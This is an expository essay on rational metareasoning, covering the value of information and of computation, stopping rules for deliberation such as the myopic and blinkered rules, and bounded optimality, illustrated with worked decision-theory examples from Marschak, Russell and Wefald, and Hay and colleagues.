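# Rational metareasoning and the value of computation: when extra thinking stops paying

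## The question, and the decision theory behind it

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how much to think before acting. It grew out of decision theory in the 1960s. It treats a step of thought as an act like any other, which takes time or effort and is worth taking only if it can be expected to improve the decision enough to justify them. Most work on the subject concerns minds with too little time. The less familiar question here is how much better a mind's decisions would be if it could think for centuries between one event in the world and the next, but learned nothing new in between.

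The question arises for AI in particular, because a computer program need not run at the pace of a human brain. The usual measure of how much thinking a mind does is subjective time, the time a human would need to do the same thinking. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one goes through a million subjective days, or about 2,700 subjective years, in each calendar day. An hour's wait for a reply lasts 114 subjective years. Subjective time measures only the amount of thinking, whose value depends on the decision it serves.

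### What a fact is worth

In decision theory, each possible outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is for the person choosing. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the classical argument for this rule, that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility.

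Marschak (1968), in *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding*, gives the example of a traveller deciding on Thursday night whether to fly west on Saturday morning for an important appointment. The plane will arrive on time in good weather and crash in dangerous weather. The traveller puts the chance of dangerous weather at 10%. Marschak assigns no utilities, so this example uses 100 for arriving safely, 95 for staying put and missing the appointment, and 0 for death. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple, though few people would rate missing an appointment a twentieth as bad as dying. Flying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Staying has a utility of 95, so the traveller stays.

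Now the traveller notices a barometer in the hotel. On Thursday, it has an 80% chance of showing high pressure if Saturday's weather will be good, and an 80% chance of showing low pressure if the weather will be dangerous. The probability of a high reading is therefore 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and after one the chance of good weather is 0.72/0.74, or 97.3%. Flying then has an expected utility of 97.3, compared with 95 for staying, so the traveller flies. After a low reading, the chance of good weather drops to 69% and the traveller stays. The expected utility of looking first and choosing afterwards is 0.74 × 97.3 + 0.26 × 95 = 96.7. The value of the information is the 1.7 increase over the expected utility without the barometer, which was 95.

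In general:

value of information = (average, over the possible findings, of the expected utility of the best option given that finding) − (expected utility of the best option now)

Information helps only because it lets the traveller choose after seeing the finding, instead of making one choice that has to serve for every finding. Its value can't exceed the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning everything relevant before choosing. A traveller who could learn Saturday's weather for certain would fly in the good 90% of cases and stay in the other 10%, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 95 = 99.5. That is 4.5 more than the best choice without information, so no barometer, radio report or expert can be worth more than 4.5 to this traveller.

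Marschak describes two other barometers. One is a weaker version of the first, right 60% of the time in either kind of weather. The other always shows high pressure before good weather, but is equally likely to show high or low pressure before dangerous weather.

| What the traveller consults | Expected utility of the best plan | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 0 |
| Barometer right 60% of the time | 95 | 0 |
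| Barometer never wrong about good weather, right half the time about danger | 95 | 0 |
| Barometer right 80% of the time | 96.7 | 1.7 |
| Perfect information | 99.5 | 4.5 |

The two zeros are exact, as the barometer that is never wrong in good weather shows. A low reading on it proves that the plane would crash, but the traveller was not going to board the plane anyway. A high reading raises the chance of good weather only to 94.7%, so flying is worth 94.7 and staying is still better. The traveller therefore stays whatever the reading, and a finding that cannot change the choice is worth nothing, however surprising or certain it is.

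The value of an instrument's information therefore depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose the appointment matters more, so that missing it has a utility of only 80. Without a barometer, the traveller would now fly, for an expected utility of 90. The instrument that was worthless in the earlier case raises this to 94, while the 80% barometer raises it only to 92.8. Marschak finds that the two instruments are equally valuable when missing the appointment is one-seventh as bad as death.

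On average, reading the barometer cannot improve the outlook for flying, so that is not why the traveller gains. The chance of good weather will be 97.3% after one reading and 69% after the other. Weighted by how likely each reading is, these average to the 90% the traveller started with. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, makes this a condition on any sensible forecast of one's own beliefs, so a person can expect to change their mind but cannot know beforehand in which direction.

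Icard traces the theory to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961 and Ronald Howard's of 1966, and notes an independent version in the Soviet Union and many of the crucial observations in Frank Ramsey's work of the 1920s. One of its theorems is that free information never lowers the expected quality of a choice, since the chooser can ignore it. This can fail in a game, for instance, where a player can lose by learning something if the opponents know that the player has learned it. Information is seldom free, so its cost must be subtracted from its value. Doing so assumes that cost and utility add up on a single scale, which Marschak warns that economists have reason to doubt because they know about risk aversion.

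### From facts to thoughts

So far we have assumed that the traveller's calculations take no time or effort. That assumption is harmless in a small example but may not be in a large one. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming*, a study of planning under uncertainty, treats the value of perfect information as the most a planner should spend on any survey, but settles for estimates of it because the exact figure would often take a prohibitive amount of calculation. Since calculation also takes time and effort, we can ask how much it improves the decision.

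Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, answered by treating a calculation like an experiment. The analyst starts with a primary decision, such as how much to bid for a contract, and then considers procedures that might improve it, including a full analysis, a numerical approximation and a Monte Carlo analysis, which estimates a quantity by running many random simulations. The result of each procedure may change the bid, and the procedure is worth the expected improvement in the bid. Matheson includes clairvoyance, meaning perfect information, in the same comparison.

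The traveller's arithmetic carries over without alteration. Suppose there is no barometer, but the traveller has a notebook full of pressure readings from the past week and could spend the evening working out a forecast from them. If the forecast would be right 80% of the time, the evening's work is worth 1.7, less whatever the evening costs. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the answer comes from a needle or from a page of long division. (The formal version of this quantity is the value of computation.)

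Icard gives an example adapted from the philosopher Ian Hacking. A scientist must tell the local authorities whether to expect ice on the roads, and the chances are even. A correct warning of ice has a utility of 15 and a false warning −20, while a correct all-clear has a utility of 10 and a false all-clear −25. If the scientist must report at once, a warning is the better choice, with an expected utility of −2.5. A computer simulation would raise the chance of a correct report to three in four, whichever result it gave. The expected utility would then be 3.75, or 1.25 after subtracting 2.5 for the computing time and delay, so the scientist should run the simulation. (Icard prints a lower total because of an error in one term.) If the computing time and delay reduced utility by 7 instead, the scientist should report immediately.

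I. J. Good, a British statistician, had the same idea independently and proposed in 1968 to use it to control the search of a chess program. Such a program makes two decisions at every turn, which *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) places on separate levels. The object level is the choice of an act in the world, here the move. The metalevel is the choice of what to compute and when to stop, which in chess means choosing which lines of play to follow, how deep to go, and when to move a piece. A program that follows every line to the same depth wastes most of its effort on moves it will never play. The paper also distinguishes computing from experimenting. A real-world trial has all the consequences of the act itself, while the effort a simulation takes usually doesn't depend on how good or bad the simulated act is, so the traveller can imagine a crash as easily as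 a safe landing.

Good later called this ideal "type II" rationality. Ordinary, or "type I", rationality is the maximisation of expected utility with thinking assumed to be free. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes Good's 1971 paper, which defines type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." A type II chess player with a minute on the clock tries to use that minute to find the best move it can in the time, which may not be the best move on the board.

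The economist Herbert Simon had proposed a different response to the same limits. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described a decision-maker who sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it, as a house-seller might accept the first offer of $15,000 or more. This is called satisficing. A satisficer need not estimate how much time and effort further search would take or what it would gain, which is the central problem for a type II reasoner.

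### What thinking can settle

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms had become the standard foundation for expected utility, raised a problem with them. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, and the axioms require people to act on everything that follows from what they know. Someone who applies the axioms strictly must therefore work out the digit, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several attempts to fix this. One of them, Good's, is to imagine an accomplice who knows the digit and won't tell, and to treat the uncertainty as being about the accomplice. Icard argues that the practical problem of how long to go on calculating can be handled without solving the logical one, as long as a person's probabilities are allowed to change through thinking alone.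 Good called such probabilities dynamic.

A bet on the trillionth digit of π involves computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. More thinking can remove it. A bet on tomorrow's coin toss involves empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world that only observation can remove. Suppose a correct guess wins $10 in each case. A blind guess at the digit is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1. Knowing the digit would add $9, and a person with enough time could gain all of it by calculation. A guess at the coin toss is worth $5, and knowing the result would add another $5. The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what thinking can add to either bet, but thinking can add nothing to the coin bet because the evidence already in hand doesn't reveal how the coin will land.

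"Can remove" here means "can remove in principle." Russell and Subramanian mention chess programs that would eventually return the right move but might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, so even a million-fold speed-up would barely help.

Most real decisions involve both uncertainty that thinking can reduce and uncertainty that requires new information, and the two are hard for the person deciding to tell apart. Icard gives the example of a driver choosing between two highways. The driver can try to remember where the roadworks were, or infer the likely traffic from the day and hour. Either may change the choice without any new observation. Icard calls these questions to oneself, in contrast with the questions that an experimenter puts to nature. But the driver can't discover an accident that happened on one of the roads ten minutes ago just by thinking.

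The traveller's forecast has the same mixture. Some of the doubt about Saturday comes from pressure readings that the traveller has written down but not yet worked through, and the rest comes from weather that has not yet formed. Suppose the traveller could think a million times faster than a human and put off the choice until Saturday morning. The roughly thirty-six hours between Thursday evening and the departure would then allow 4,100 subjective years of thought, with no new readings. Perfect information would be worth 4.5. How much of that value could thought alone deliver, and after how many years would the traveller do as well to stop?

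## What a computation is worth, and when to stop

At any point before Saturday's flight, the traveller can either choose or do one more calculation. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, worked out how to compare these options for programs that play board games. They measured the value of each search step in the same units of utility as the value of a move.

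### The value of computation

Russell and Wefald gave the general definition in a 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, and Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises it in symbols. Let α be the act that looks best now, and let S be a computation that the reasoner could do before acting. Square brackets stand for the situation that an act or a computation leads to. The value of the computation is:

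V(S) = U([S]) − U([α])

This is the utility of the situation after computing, minus the utility of acting at once. Suppose the reasoner will act straight after S, and let α<sub>S</sub> be the act that looks best by then. The value then separates into a benefit and a cost:

V(S) = (U(α<sub>S</sub>) − U(α)) − (cost of the time that S takes)

The reasoner cannot know the result of S beforehand, so it has to use the expected benefit. For the scientist deciding whether to warn of ice, the simulation had an expected benefit of 6.25 and a cost of 2.5, so its value was 3.75.

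Most computations are followed by others before the reasoner acts, which makes U([S]) harder to calculate. Russell and Wefald average over the continuations, weighting each by its probability and subtracting a penalty for the time it takes. If the reasoner will continue optimally, the result is the value of computation in its full sense. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) define this value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the whole sequence of computations.

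Sometimes a step is worth taking only because of what can follow it. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, give the example of two rooms, one with two boxes of money and one with five. A visitor chooses a room and may then take the money from one box. The rooms are equally good if the visitor has to pick a box blind, but the room with five is better if the visitor can look into the boxes first. Suppose each box holds a random amount between $0 and $100. A blind pick is worth $50 on average in either room, but the best of two boxes is worth $67 on average and the best of five is worth $83.

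*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, first published in 1990) gives the resulting rule, under which the reasoner keeps doing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has positive net value, then takes the act that looks best. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that stopping at this point is optimal, provided that the value of each computation includes its best continuation. It also proves that a computation, like free information, never has negative value before its cost is subtracted. Both results assume that the reasoner's probabilities are sound and that thinking affects only the final choice and the total cost. Under those conditions, thinking longer can be a mistake only because of its cost.

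### Thinking as a series of decisions

Hay and colleagues set up the metalevel problem so that small cases have exact solutions. They describe it as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which each choice leads, with known probabilities, to a new state and a reward. Here the state is the list of results so far. The reasoner can run another computation, which costs c and adds a result to the list. Or it can stop, which pays the expected value of whichever option looks best given the list. The value of any plan is therefore:

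(expected value of the option finally chosen) − c × (expected number of computations)

One of their models is a simple choice between two options. The first is known to be worth 0.5. The second is worth 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The reasoner will choose only once, but can first simulate the second option as often as it likes. Each simulation succeeds with that same probability. After s successes in n simulations, the expected probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before any simulation it is 1/2, so the two options look equally good.

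The first simulation is as likely to succeed as to fail. After a success, the uncertain option is worth 2/3 and the reasoner takes it. After a failure it is worth only 1/3, so the reasoner takes the known 0.5. The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, which is 1/12 more than the choice was worth at the start.

Suppose the reasoner runs two simulations before choosing. Zero, one and two successes are equally likely, and they make the uncertain option worth 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The best choice is then worth 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4, which again averages 7/12, so the second simulation adds nothing. With three simulations, the uncertain option is worth 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 or 4/5, and the best choice is worth 0.6 on average. The gain over choosing at once rises to 1/10.

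The same sum works for any number of simulations, because every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely. The gain before costs is:

- n/(8(n + 1)) if n is even
- (n + 1)/(8(n + 2)) if n is odd

| Simulations before choosing | Gain over choosing at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.124 |
| No limit | 0.125 |

Every even-numbered simulation adds nothing by itself. After an odd number of simulations, the numbers of successes and failures can't be equal, so one more result can at most produce a tie. The two options are then equally good, and the reasoner loses nothing by keeping its earlier choice.

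The limit of 1/8 is the value of knowing the frequency exactly. Half the time the frequency is above 0.5, and it then averages 0.75, which is an improvement of 0.25 half the time, or 1/8 on average. Knowing whether the option will pay when it is actually chosen would be worth twice as much, 1/4, but no number of simulations can reveal that.

The second simulation is worthless even though it is informative. After one success, there is a 3/4 chance that the uncertain option is the better one. A second simulation raises that chance to 7/8 or lowers it to 1/2, but the reasoner makes the same choice either way. Tuisov constructs problems in which the most informative computation has an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the most valuable one. Information and value coincide in one special case, where the task is to state probabilities and the score is the logarithm of the probability given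 to the truth.

### The myopic rule

Working out the full value of a computation means considering everything that might follow it, which is usually too much work. Russell and Wefald therefore made a "single-step assumption" and valued each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues call the resulting policy myopic.

In the two-option example, the myopic rule recommends running the first simulation if doing so reduces utility by less than 1/12. A second simulation would then add nothing if it were the last, so the reasoner stops after one. This happens however small the reduction per simulation is, even a millionth of a unit, and the reasoner gets only two-thirds of the available gain of 1/8.

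Suppose that each simulation reduces the reasoner's utility by 0.01. The myopic reasoner runs one simulation and gains 0.083, for a net gain of 0.073. Committing to five simulations in advance gains 0.107, but the net gain is only 0.057. Working backwards from the longest run that could be worthwhile gives the optimal rule, which is to stop as soon as successes and failures differ by two, or after the fifth simulation if they never do. This takes 2.8 simulations on average and yields a net gain of 0.077. Under this rule, the second simulation is worth running because, if it produces a tie, the third can change the choice.

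The myopic rule can even prevent a reasoner from starting. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard costs 20. Each city begins with a 10% chance of severe damage, so leaving people in place has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. In their model, one simulation without severe damage lowers the chance to 5%. The expected cost of staying is then 1, the same as evacuating, so the first simulation alone is worth nothing. A second simulation without severe damage would lower the expected cost of staying to 0.67. Two simulations together save an average of 0.285 per city in the model, but a myopic manager would run neither if simulations had any cost.

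Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic rule is still optimal when returns diminish, meaning each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. *DeepJEPA* (2026) relies on this in a world model, a network that predicts what would follow from an action. The network can refine each prediction up to four times and continues only while the predicted gain from one more refinement exceeds a threshold.

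Russell and Wefald concluded that the single-step assumption was untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello used it and beat a program running alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta, the standard method, examines every line of play to a fixed depth except those that cannot affect the result. Russell's later version decided separately whether to examine each possible reply. Against an alpha-beta program looking six moves ahead, it won six games of eight while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to measure its playing strength, but the sixty-fold reduction in positions examined is large.

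Hay and colleagues prove that whenever another computation is worthwhile under the myopic rule, it is also worthwhile under the optimal rule. An optimal reasoner could do one computation and then stop, so if that plan is better than stopping now, the best plan must be too. The two-option example shows that the reverse is false. But if the myopic rule is to stop now and in every state that could follow, then stopping is optimal.

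### How long an optimal reasoner can go on

The value of perfect information limits how much an optimal reasoner will think on average. Hay and colleagues prove that:

expected number of computations ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

A plan that exceeded this limit would have an expected cost greater than its maximum gain, so the reasoner would do better to choose at once. In the two-option example, simulation can add at most 1/8. Each simulation costs 0.01, so the expected number of simulations can't exceed 12.5. The optimal rule averages 2.8, well below that limit.

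When only one option is uncertain, as in this example, an optimal reasoner also has a limit on the actual number of simulations it runs, which is 1/(4c) − 3. After n simulations, one more can add at most 1/(4(n + 3)), and only if successes and failures are level. This maximum keeps falling because each result shifts the estimate less than the one before. Once n reaches 1/(4c) − 3, a single simulation can never again add more than its cost, c, whatever the results have been. The myopic rule then stops in this state and all later ones, so the optimal rule does too.

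At a cost of c = 0.01, this cap is 22, although the optimal rule never uses more than five. The cap is useful mainly because it makes the problem finite, so a computer can find the optimal rule by working backwards from the end. The time this takes grows with 1/c², and a full account would have to include that time as a cost too.

An optimal reasoner can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues show this by changing what the reasoner believes at the start. The known option is still worth 0.5, but the other now succeeds with a frequency of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. After fifty of each, the reasoner's beliefs are the same as at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it is still worthwhile.

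In the original example, fifty successes and fifty failures would show that the frequency was close to 0.5, so it would hardly matter which option the reasoner chose. If the frequency can only be 1/3 or 2/3, the choice matters as much after a tie as it did before.

Suppose each simulation costs 0.005. The best rule is to stop when the difference reaches two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But every further pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of restoring the tie (Hay and colleagues print 1/3). No fixed limit is long enough for every run, although the chance of continuing forever is zero. About three runs in 10,000 go past twenty simulations. These runs cost more than knowing the frequency would be worth, which is 1/12, or the cost of nearly 17 simulations. The reasoner is still right to continue each time, because it can't recover the cost of earlier simulations by stopping.

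### Why choosing simulations is not a bandit problem

When several options are uncertain, the reasoner must also choose which to simulate. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to find the best one while playing them. Each pull of a poor machine loses money, so the gambler has to balance learning the rates against playing the machine that seems best so far.

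In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári applied a bandit method to game-playing programs. Their algorithm, UCT, guides Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing out many random continuations. UCT favours moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. It became the core of the successful Go program MoGo.

But Sezener and Dayan point out that UCT is designed to limit losses from simulated moves, which have no real consequences. Hay and colleagues find that, as a result, UCT gives too few simulations to options that currently look poor, even when more could change the choice. They also find that it has no rule for stopping, because bandit theory assumes that the gambler plays forever.

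John Gittins proved that a gambler can solve many bandit problems by giving each machine a score based only on that machine's record and always playing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that such a score need not exist for choosing computations, which is another difference between the two problems. In their example, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. The reasoner can find out the exact value of either uncertain option, but each time it does so subtracts 0.2 from its reward.

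The value of the known option affects which of the other two options the reasoner should examine first, even though it gives no information about them. If the known option is worth 0, the reasoner should examine the first option. The second looks best at the start, and even its lower value would beat the known option, so examining it alone could not change the choice. If the known option is worth 1, the reasoner should start with the second option, because the known option is now a good alternative if the second turns out to have its lower value. Starting with the second option has a net value of 0.2, compared with 0.14 for starting with the first.

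### Approximations that work in practice

Exact solutions can't be computed for most real decisions, so researchers have looked for estimates good enough to guide a program. An early attempt, *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), considers a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once or her heart may stop. If they aren't, a ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice if the probability of lung failure is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake would be.

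A program called Protos calculates that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. The full calculation takes nearly half an hour, in 144 parts of about 12 seconds each. The program can give upper and lower bounds on the answer at any time, and on a 1980s computer the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Horvitz and colleagues use this rate to estimate the expected value of computation, which is the benefit of calculating for a given additional time minus the harm from the delay. Delay harms the patient only if she needs the ventilator, so the expected harm depends on the probability that the program is still calculating. The program should continue while the expected value of computation is positive, and then make its recommendation.

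Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and after 72 seconds the program has placed the probability between 0.55 and 0.8. The remaining calculation would make the figure more exact but could not change the recommendation. Horvitz and colleagues found in sample cases that the program could often settle the choice well before it finished the calculation. They also define the expected value of perfect computation, the value of having the final figure immediately. This is less than the value of perfect information, because even the final figure is only a probability that her lungs are failing.

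Hay and colleagues proposed the blinkered rule as a general replacement for the myopic rule. It considers any number of further simulations, but of only one option at a time. It compares that option with the best of the others, holding their estimates fixed. Each comparison is then a problem with one uncertain option, like the two-option example, so the cap of 1/(4c) − 3 applies and a computer can solve it exactly. The blinkered rule is optimal in the two-option example itself. In a test with 25 uncertain options, it did significantly better than every other rule they tried. The myopic rule soon stopped improving as the penalty per simulation fell, because it quickly reached states in which no single simulation could change the choice.

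The blinkered rule needs starting probabilities, which a Go program doesn't have. For Go, Hay and colleagues still considered testing one option repeatedly, but replaced the exact value of those tests with an upper bound that holds for any distribution of results. The bound depends on how far the option's average could move and how likely that movement is to change which option leads. It shrinks rapidly as the gap between the options grows or as the program runs more simulations.

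They put this into Pachi, a strong Go program, to decide which next moves to simulate. UCT still guided the simulations beyond that first move. The program stopped when the bound fell below a threshold and saved its unused simulations for later turns. On a 9 × 9 board, it won 64% of its games against the ordinary UCT version when both had 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were too few simulations, and the saved simulations helped little later when there were very many. UCT was not Pachi's strongest engine, so the result compares two ways of choosing simulations and doesn't measure the best possible play.

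Sezener and Dayan extended the approach beyond the first move. Many earlier programs counted a computation as valuable only if it could immediately change which move looked best. They stopped too early, because it often takes several computations to change a choice. Sezener and Dayan calculated two values for each move. The lower one assumes that the program will do no more computation before its next few moves, and the higher one assumes that it will have resolved all its uncertainty about the positions those moves lead to. Any actual amount of further computation gives a value between the two. They tested both on peg solitaire, a puzzle in which the player removes pegs from a board. The lower value was the better guide when the program could run only a few simulations, and the higher value did as well as the best existing method when it could run many.

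Callaway and colleagues also use a lower and an upper limit, but have a program learn where between them the true value lies. Before costs, a computation is worth at least its myopic value, because the reasoner could stop straight afterwards. It is worth at most the value of perfect information. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates it as a weighted average of:

- the myopic value
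- the value of perfect information about everything
- the value of perfect information about only the matters that the computation concerns

It then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost, to allow for that of continuing. The program tries different weights on many practice decisions and keeps the weights that give the best results after costs.

One test was to predict which of two outcomes would happen, using up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence. When each piece cost 0.1, the myopic value alone accounted for the true value of computation. When each cost 0.001, the value of perfect information had the larger weight. Another test used two to five uncertain options of the kind in the two-option example, at costs from 0.0001 to 0.1 per simulation. The average results, after subtracting the cost of thinking, were:

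| Rule for choosing computations | Average net reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Learned by Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 |
| Myopic | 0.60 |
| Learned by a standard deep neural network | 0.58 |
| Always think as long as allowed | 0.20 |

The blinkered rule performs as well as the learned one here, but it requires each computation to concern a single option. Planning problems don't meet this requirement, because one fact can affect many possible routes. The learned rule earned 0.392 per step there, compared with 0.368 for an adapted blinkered rule and 0.307 for the myopic one. Always thinking for as long as allowed lost 1.74 per step.

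Callaway and colleagues then returned to the hypothetical tornado and gave the manager 24 hours and one supercomputer to run weather simulations. Each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, depending on the test. Choosing the next simulation by the learned rule led to better evacuations than dividing the simulations equally among the cities, and the benefit was larger with 30 cities than with 10. Each choice took a few thousandths of a second, which mattered little because the simulations were so slow.

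A program can also learn to control a search that already works well. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay began with UCT and used trial and error to improve how it chose simulations in the board game Hex. The learned rules beat UCT when the number of simulations was small.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) applied the idea to language models that work as agents. The agent explicitly decides what to do next and builds on earlier results. In tests with three leading models on four benchmarks, it did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, and it kept improving at budgets where direct control often levelled off. However, the agent used more of the computation it was allowed, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking more rather than from choosing better what to think about.

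## Bounded optimality and the cost of deciding how much to think

An optimal stopping rule prevents wasted thought, but finding the rule also takes thought. In the two-option example, at a cost of 0.01 per simulation, the optimal rule gains only 0.0034 more than the myopic rule, about a third of that amount. Someone who faces the choice only once is therefore better off using the myopic rule than spending even half a simulation's worth of effort on finding a better one, but they couldn't know this without first comparing the two rules.

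### The regress

Leonard Savage raised this worry in 1954. It would be realistic, he thought, to treat calculation as an act that a person has to choose, but Icard quotes his suspicion that doing so formally leads to "fruitless and endless regression." The argument has four steps:

1. Thinking has a cost, so a rational agent should think about a choice only as much as is worthwhile.
2. To do so rationally, the agent must first work out how much thinking is worthwhile.
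3. Working this out is itself thinking, and it has a cost too.
4. The same requirements therefore apply to this further thinking, and to any thinking about it.

An agent that met all these requirements could never start, because each piece of thinking would have to wait for another. Philosophers still discuss the problem, and *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) treats it as one of two paradoxes that call for a single solution.

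The requirement to work things out first is the doubtful step. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out in 1949 that behaviour can meet a standard without anyone having considered it. A driver who reaches a fork at top speed does well to take either road at once, and would do worse to stop and establish that there was no time to think. Icard puts the point as three claims that cannot all be true: that we can consult decision theory before every choice, that consulting it is a form of deliberation, and that deliberating is sometimes the wrong thing to do. Icard gives up the first claim, but we can still use the theory from outside to judge how well an agent divides its time between thinking and acting.

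Ian Hacking gave Savage a more practical answer in 1967, arguing that thinking about thinking usually takes so little effort that it can be ignored. A scientist might spend ten minutes with a pencil choosing between two calculations that would each take a computer hours. Icard objects that this works only because the example has a single level of metareasoning that takes little effort, and other cases may not be like it.

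### Judging programs instead of deliberations

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what has to be optimal. They distinguish four standards of rationality, which chess can illustrate:

| Standard | What has to be best | A chess program that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The act at every moment, given the evidence so far | Would play the best move with no delay for thinking |
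| Calculative rationality | The eventual answer, judged as of the moment when thinking began | Would find the best move, perhaps 10<sup>50</sup> times too late |
| Metalevel rationality | The combination of computations and act, for each decision | Would search exactly the right lines for the time available |
| Bounded optimality | The program, for a given machine and environment | Would score at least as well on average as any other program the machine can run |

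No chess program can be perfectly rational, because choosing a move takes time. A calculatively rational program is easy to write, since it only has to search every line to the end of the game, but it would run out of time long before it finished. Metalevel rationality is Good's type II rationality applied to one decision at a time. It accounts for the time a search takes, but not the time needed to choose the search.

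Suppose the best use of the next minute in a chess position is to examine a particular queen sacrifice. A program can't know this before it has looked at the position, so it may spend the minute on other moves. It then fails the metalevel standard, however sensible its method. Bounded optimality applies to the method rather than to each choice of what to examine. A program that looks at captures first will waste time in some positions, but it is still bounded optimal if it wins more games than any other program that could run on the same computer.

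Formally, V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of the results when machine M runs program l in environment E. The bounded-optimal program has the highest V of all the programs M can run.

This ends the regress because V already reflects the time spent thinking at every level. When a program spends time choosing what to think about, it has less time to think about the move, and this affects its results. The best program may contain several levels of metareasoning or none, but in either case the machine just runs it and has no earlier decision to make.

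Judging a method over many decisions also justifies putting more effort into designing it. The optimal rule in the two-option example adds only 0.0034 for a single choice, but over a thousand such choices it adds 3.4, about as much as 340 simulations would subtract, so a designer could reasonably spend some time deriving it. Russell and Subramanian compare their proposal to the move in ethics from judging single acts by their consequences to judging general rules. The metalevel standard and bounded optimality coincide if a program makes only one decision in one situation.

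The designer still has to find the best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2<sup>26</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian do not say which. Their definition guarantees that a best program exists but gives no way to identify it, and it leaves out the effort of searching for it. The designer therefore has to decide how long to keep looking for a better design, which is a version of the original problem.

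### An example with a provably best program

Russell and Subramanian found a program for a much simpler machine, a mail sorter, and proved it was the best one. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has a set of neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to sort the current one using the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or reject it if none has.

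If the designer knows when the next letter will arrive, the best program is a single network, the most accurate one that will finish in time. A single network is also best if each second of delay reduces the value of the answer by the same amount. But if letters arrive unpredictably, running several networks in sequence can do better, because a quick network provides an answer in case the next letter comes early. With forty networks there are about a trillion sequences to consider, even after ruling out those that run a more accurate network before a less accurate one. Russell and Subramanian give a method that builds the best sequence step by step without checking them all.

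In a simulation, accuracy rose from 59% for a one-second network to 83% for two seconds and 99% for five. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks earned about 7% more utility per second than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's performance hardly changed when arrival times became more variable. The accuracy curve was an assumption, so a real sorting office might gain more or less.

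The designer does not need to know each network's exact accuracy. If each network comes within 0.02 of the best possible one for its running time, and each accuracy estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most 0.04. Learning from experience can therefore replace some of the designer's work, at least for machines this simple.

### Unknown deadlines and faster machines

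Exact bounded optimality is hard to prove for anything much larger than the mail sorter, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it on machine M if there are a speed-up factor k and a level of difficulty n<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of difficulty above n<sub>0</sub>:

worst result of l on a machine k times as fast as M ≥ worst result of l′ on M

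The "worst result" is the lowest value the program achieves in any environment of that difficulty. The same k has to work against every rival. A program that meets this standard may be wasteful, but running it k times faster makes up for the waste, however hard the problems become, so the standard means little if k is enormous.

The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs themselves determine when they stop. Russell and Subramanian say one could also slow the entire environment by a factor of k, but they consider this a less realistic version of the same thing. The slowed environment fairly describes the situation of a mind that runs k times faster than its surroundings change.

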